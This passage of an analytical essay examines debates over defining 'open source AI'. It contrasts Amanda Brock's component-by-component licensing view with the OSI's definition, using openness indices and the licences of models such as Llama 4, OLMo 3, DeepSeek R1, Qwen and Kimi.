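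After ten months, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) gave the OSAID a mixed assessment. In its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), the OSI welcomed new open datasets and the release of more training code with models such as DeepSeek R1, but it did not show that the OSAID had caused either. It also complained that many people still used "open source AI" to mean open weights only. Perens took the report as a sign of failure, since the OSI had hoped to reduce open washing and was still struggling with it. Brock told FOSS Force in December 2025 that companies were still misdescribing partly open technology as open source.

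Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk wrote in 2026 that adoption of the definition "has been minimal", though he had doubted from the start that the term "open source" could extend to AI. In August the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reported that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla study had OSI-approved licences, but added that this did not mean they met the OSAID. The OSI now has a fellowship whose tasks include building consensus on what an AI system needs to "carry the Open Source label", a question version 1.0 of the definition was meant to settle.

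## Judging software, weights and data separately

Brock would judge each part of an AI system, rather than the system as a whole, by the definitions and licences written for that kind of material. She would add a new definition, such as the Open Model Definition she suggested in 2025, only where no existing one fits. She told FOSS Force that defining openness in AI is possible and meaningful only at the level of components. Her list of components includes software, data, models, weights and agents.

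Brock expects users to push the industry toward judging each component separately. Many companies already ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a product, and she told FOSS Force that people increasingly want one for AI. A company that plans to run a model for years needs to know which parts it can inspect, change or replace, and it can't learn that from one label for the whole system.

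### Whether every part must be open

Brock does not say that weights, training data and code must all be open. If a developer publishes weights under an unrestricted licence and withholds the data, her approach treats the weights as open and the data as closed. She still defines open source by licensing. In September 2026 she agreed that open source means sharing code under a licence, and added that the licence should comply with the OSD (transcript of *Sovereignty, policy, and OpenUK with Amanda Brock*, Bressers, 2026). When she said that doing only this often "doesn't work", she was talking about what makes a project succeed.

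Her statements don't settle what to call a whole system when some of its parts are closed. OpenUK's *written evidence (LLM0115)* to a 2023 House of Lords inquiry into large language models came closer to an answer, arguing that "each component and the whole" must be considered in deciding what counts as open source AI. It also said that trust in training data requires transparency, which could mean a good description of the data, as in the OSAID, and not necessarily its release. Yet it called Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, open source software, giving only its Apache 2.0 licence as the reason.

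### Indices, frameworks and licences

The most detailed tool Brock cites comes from Radboud University in the Netherlands, where Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse began grading models component by component. Their work is now the European Open Source AI Index, which covered 123 models in July 2026. Reviewers mark each component open, partial or closed and link to their evidence. Under the rules in the index's *Main database of generative AI systems*, for example, training data is open if outsiders can inspect all the sources, partial if they can inspect some, and closed if they can inspect none.

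Brock and OpenUK both describe 14 components, but the European Open Source AI Index now lists 12. It has dropped two that concerned ease of access: whether people could get the model as a software package, and whether they could use it through an online interface.

One of the remaining criteria, licensing, fits poorly with Brock's view that data needs its own licences. A project gets full marks only if everything, including its data sources, is under OSI-approved licences.

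The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework assesses how complete and how open a release is. According to OpenUK, this work led to the Open Model, Data and Weights licence (OpenMDW), which NVIDIA has adopted for its Nemotron, Cosmos and Isaac GR00T models. Software licences were not written for weights, and OpenMDW helps with that problem. But it puts several kinds of material under one licence, which is close to the mixing Brock warns against. The foundation's older Community Data Licence Agreement, created with Microsoft, fits her principle better because it covers only data.

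The Open Weights Definition of February 2025 also covers only one component. It does not guarantee the freedom to modify a model, so a licence could apparently meet it and still forbid fine-tuning, one of the main reasons to download weights. Brock was still suggesting an Open Model Definition seven months later, so she apparently did not think the earlier definition had filled the gap.

OpenUK also cites Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. IBM scored highest in the latest edition with 95, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. The method also changed, so the fall since 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. OpenUK notes that the 2024 scores were self-reported, and that the share of companies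 willing to report fell from 74% to 30%.

Stanford's questions are narrower than Radboud's. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* records that DeepSeek had not disclosed the name of its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta zero for failing to name its largest public data sources. These questions are about disclosure, so a company could score well on many of them without releasing any weights.

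### Llama 4 and OLMo 3

The European Open Source AI Index is most useful for comparing two models one component at a time. The table draws on its *Llama 4* entry and its *OLMo* entry, which covers version 3.1 of a model family from the non-profit institute Ai2.

| Component | Llama 4 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training data | Described only in general terms, including public Facebook and Instagram posts | Released, with its use documented |
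| Fine-tuning data | Undisclosed | Released |
| Weights | Available after accepting Meta's licence and giving personal information | Available to download |
| Training code | Withheld; Meta published only inference code | Released |
| Research papers | None; a web page introduces the model | A detailed preprint and a conference paper |
| Model card | Provides the required information | Gives an overview and links to full details |
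| Datasheet describing the data | None | Released |
| Licence | Llama 4 Community License, not OSI-approved | Apache 2.0, OSI-approved |

Brock's test distinguishes these models only by their licences, shown in the last row. If Meta moved Llama 4 to Apache 2.0, the rows on data and training code would stay the same. Outsiders could then use Llama 4 for any purpose, but they still couldn't search its training text or repeat its training, both of which they can do with OLMo 3.

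Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, also ranked OLMo first when it launched its own openness index. OLMo scored 89, and a model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored 67.

### What DeepSeek R1's licence leaves out

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is close to the hypothetical Llama under Apache 2.0. Its weights pass Brock's test because DeepSeek released them, along with the code, under the MIT licence. DeepSeek also invited people to "distill & commercialize freely". Distilling means training another model on R1's output, and the Llama 2 licence banned using Llama 2's output this way.

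DeepSeek disclosed very little about how it made R1. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry, the company reported that the main training data contained 14.8 trillion tokens in Chinese and English but did not specify its sources. The fine-tuning data is also undocumented, and the R1 repository contains no training code.

Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), two of the index's researchers, called DeepSeek's models "open weights" at best and too closed for serious auditing. Without the data and code, they argued, nobody could verify the claims in the company's technical reports. For example, a researcher who suspected that R1's training data included the answers to a test could not search the data to check.

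Good documentation makes up for some of this. OpenUK says R1's documentation was good enough for Hugging Face to start on its own version within days. But nobody can learn what was in DeepSeek's training data from a model trained on other data.

The company's later V4 model has the same gap. In the model card, DeepSeek (2026) puts the weights and code under the MIT license but describes the main training data only as "public" or "licensed".

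Brock's component approach marks R1's weights as open and its data as closed, a distinction the licence test misses. That distinction is lost if people call the whole model open source because of the licence on its weights, as OpenUK did with Falcon.

### Licences by version

Sources disagree about DeepSeek's licence because the company changed it. In September 2025, FOSS Force reported that DeepSeek's weights had a custom licence that did not meet the OSD, while OpenUK's 2026 report says that R1's weights are under the MIT licence. The custom licence applied to the original V3, the model R1 was built on. That licence (DeepSeek, 2023) bans all military use and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. Anyone who passes on a modified version must impose the same bans.

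DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an updated V3 moved to the same licence that March. FOSS Force's description was therefore about six months out of date. The European index still treats R1's MIT licence as a "claim", presumably because V3's original licence requires derived models to keep its restrictions. But that requirement binds people who receive V3 from DeepSeek, so it should not stop DeepSeek from licensing its own later model differently.

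Alibaba's Qwen models also vary in how open they are. OpenUK says the family is under Apache 2.0 and has more than 200,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, but that Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen 3.7. Some earlier Qwen models had a custom licence. In preliminary findings presented in October 2025, the study *open source ai discovery* listed Qwen's among the custom licences that restrict use and are increasingly common on flagship models.

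Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, has made the licence for its Kimi models stricter. The Kimi K2 licence adds one condition to the MIT licence. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The OSD allows authors to require credit, but this condition treats large companies differently. The Kimi K3 licence goes further and restricts commercial use. Under the terms Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months.

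| Model | Licence on the weights | Result under Brock's test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, original release | DeepSeek's own, with banned uses | Fails |
| DeepSeek R1, updated V3 and V4 | MIT | Passes |
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | Apache 2.0 | Passes |
| Kimi K2 | MIT, plus a display rule for large products | Doubtful |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own, with a revenue limit for hosting companies | Fails |

### Her forecast of August 2023

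In August 2023 Brock forecast that no significant language model would be licensed as open source. By her own licence test, she was wrong. Falcon was arguably already a counterexample, since OpenUK told the Lords that it was open source. R1 is a clearer one, because its weights are under an OSI-approved licence and it was certainly significant, since NVIDIA's share price fell 17% after its release.

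The forecast looks better if an open-source model must also come with its training code and detailed information about its data. R1 would then not count, and the main challenge to the forecast would be OLMo 3, which is much less well known. But to defend the forecast this way, Brock would have to rely on requirements like those of the OSAID, which she rejects.

She was right that many leading developers would want to keep some commercial control, as Meta did with Llama and Moonshot did with K3.

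### From "open source AI" to "AI openness"

In 2025 Brock told FOSS Force that "wherever possible" she and OpenUK avoid the term "open source AI". OpenUK's *AI Openness Update Report* (2025) described a wider move towards "AI openness" and "public interest AI". OpenUK later said it had retitled its reports to cover these terms without being distracted by arguments about what they mean.

OpenUK has not kept to this consistently. The executive summary of its July 2026 report has the heading "China now leads open source AI" and names DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Kimi. In her signed introduction, Brock describes China's models and American-built software as "both being open source". That description is defensible for the weights of R1 and of the Apache-licensed Qwen models, but not for Kimi K3. OpenUK published the report on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released K3's weights. Moonshot was more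 careful, and Willison credits it with consistently calling K3 "open weight".

The OSI has also begun to use the broader language. In May 2026 it presented a vision of "AI openness" to the G7's digital ministers, which OpenUK saw as a shift in the OSI's thinking. The ministers called the meaning of open source AI disputed, and said that the traditional definition of open source "provides pointers" but that "further clarification is needed".

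The change of language is only weak evidence that the OSI now accepts Brock's alternative, because the G7's criteria still largely follow the OSAID. OpenUK says only that future work might "perhaps" consider judging components separately.

### Whether people can use a spectrum

Julia Ferraioli, an open-source strategist at Amazon Web Services, told a conference in August 2024 that people want a spectrum of openness but also tend to want a yes-or-no answer. In remarks reported by Williams, she said a spectrum can be useful but is hard to put into practice. The OECD has had a similar difficulty. Its primer describes openness as a spectrum across code, documentation and data, then concentrates on open-weight models "for practical reasons".

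The rankings support her view. IBM ranked first in Stanford's index, but its Granite model ranked 71st of 123 in the European index in August 2026. The two indices measure different things, so both results can be correct, but they don't help a buyer who wants a single answer.

A model can rank high even if companies may not use it. WizardLM, from Microsoft and Peking University, was 45th in the European list, ahead of R1 at 66th. But WizardLM is based on the first Llama, which Meta licensed only for research, while anyone can use R1 commercially. To find out whether it may use a model, a company would need to read the entry on licensing instead of relying on the overall rank.

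Allison Randal, who chaired the board of the Software Freedom Conservancy, objected to giving partial credit, telling the same conference that people need "a clear aspirational point" and should not call anything short of it open source. Brock agrees about the label, but Randal also wants a standard for AI systems to aim at, whether or not it comes from the OSI. Brock's approach has no such standard for a whole system, so a developer that has released its weights under Apache 2.0 has less reason to release its data.

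Laws also have to be definite, because a company either has a duty or is exempt from it. In its evidence to the Lords, OpenUK suggested matching legal benefits and liability to different levels of openness. It compared regulating everything labelled "open source" in the same way to applying identical rules to lorries, cars and bicycles. OpenUK's proposal could work, but legislators would have to decide which kind of openness earned which benefit, and they could not work that out from an overall score.

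They could instead ask a yes-or-no question about each component. The EU's AI Act already does this to some extent, because an open licence can exempt a provider from some duties but not from summarising its training data.
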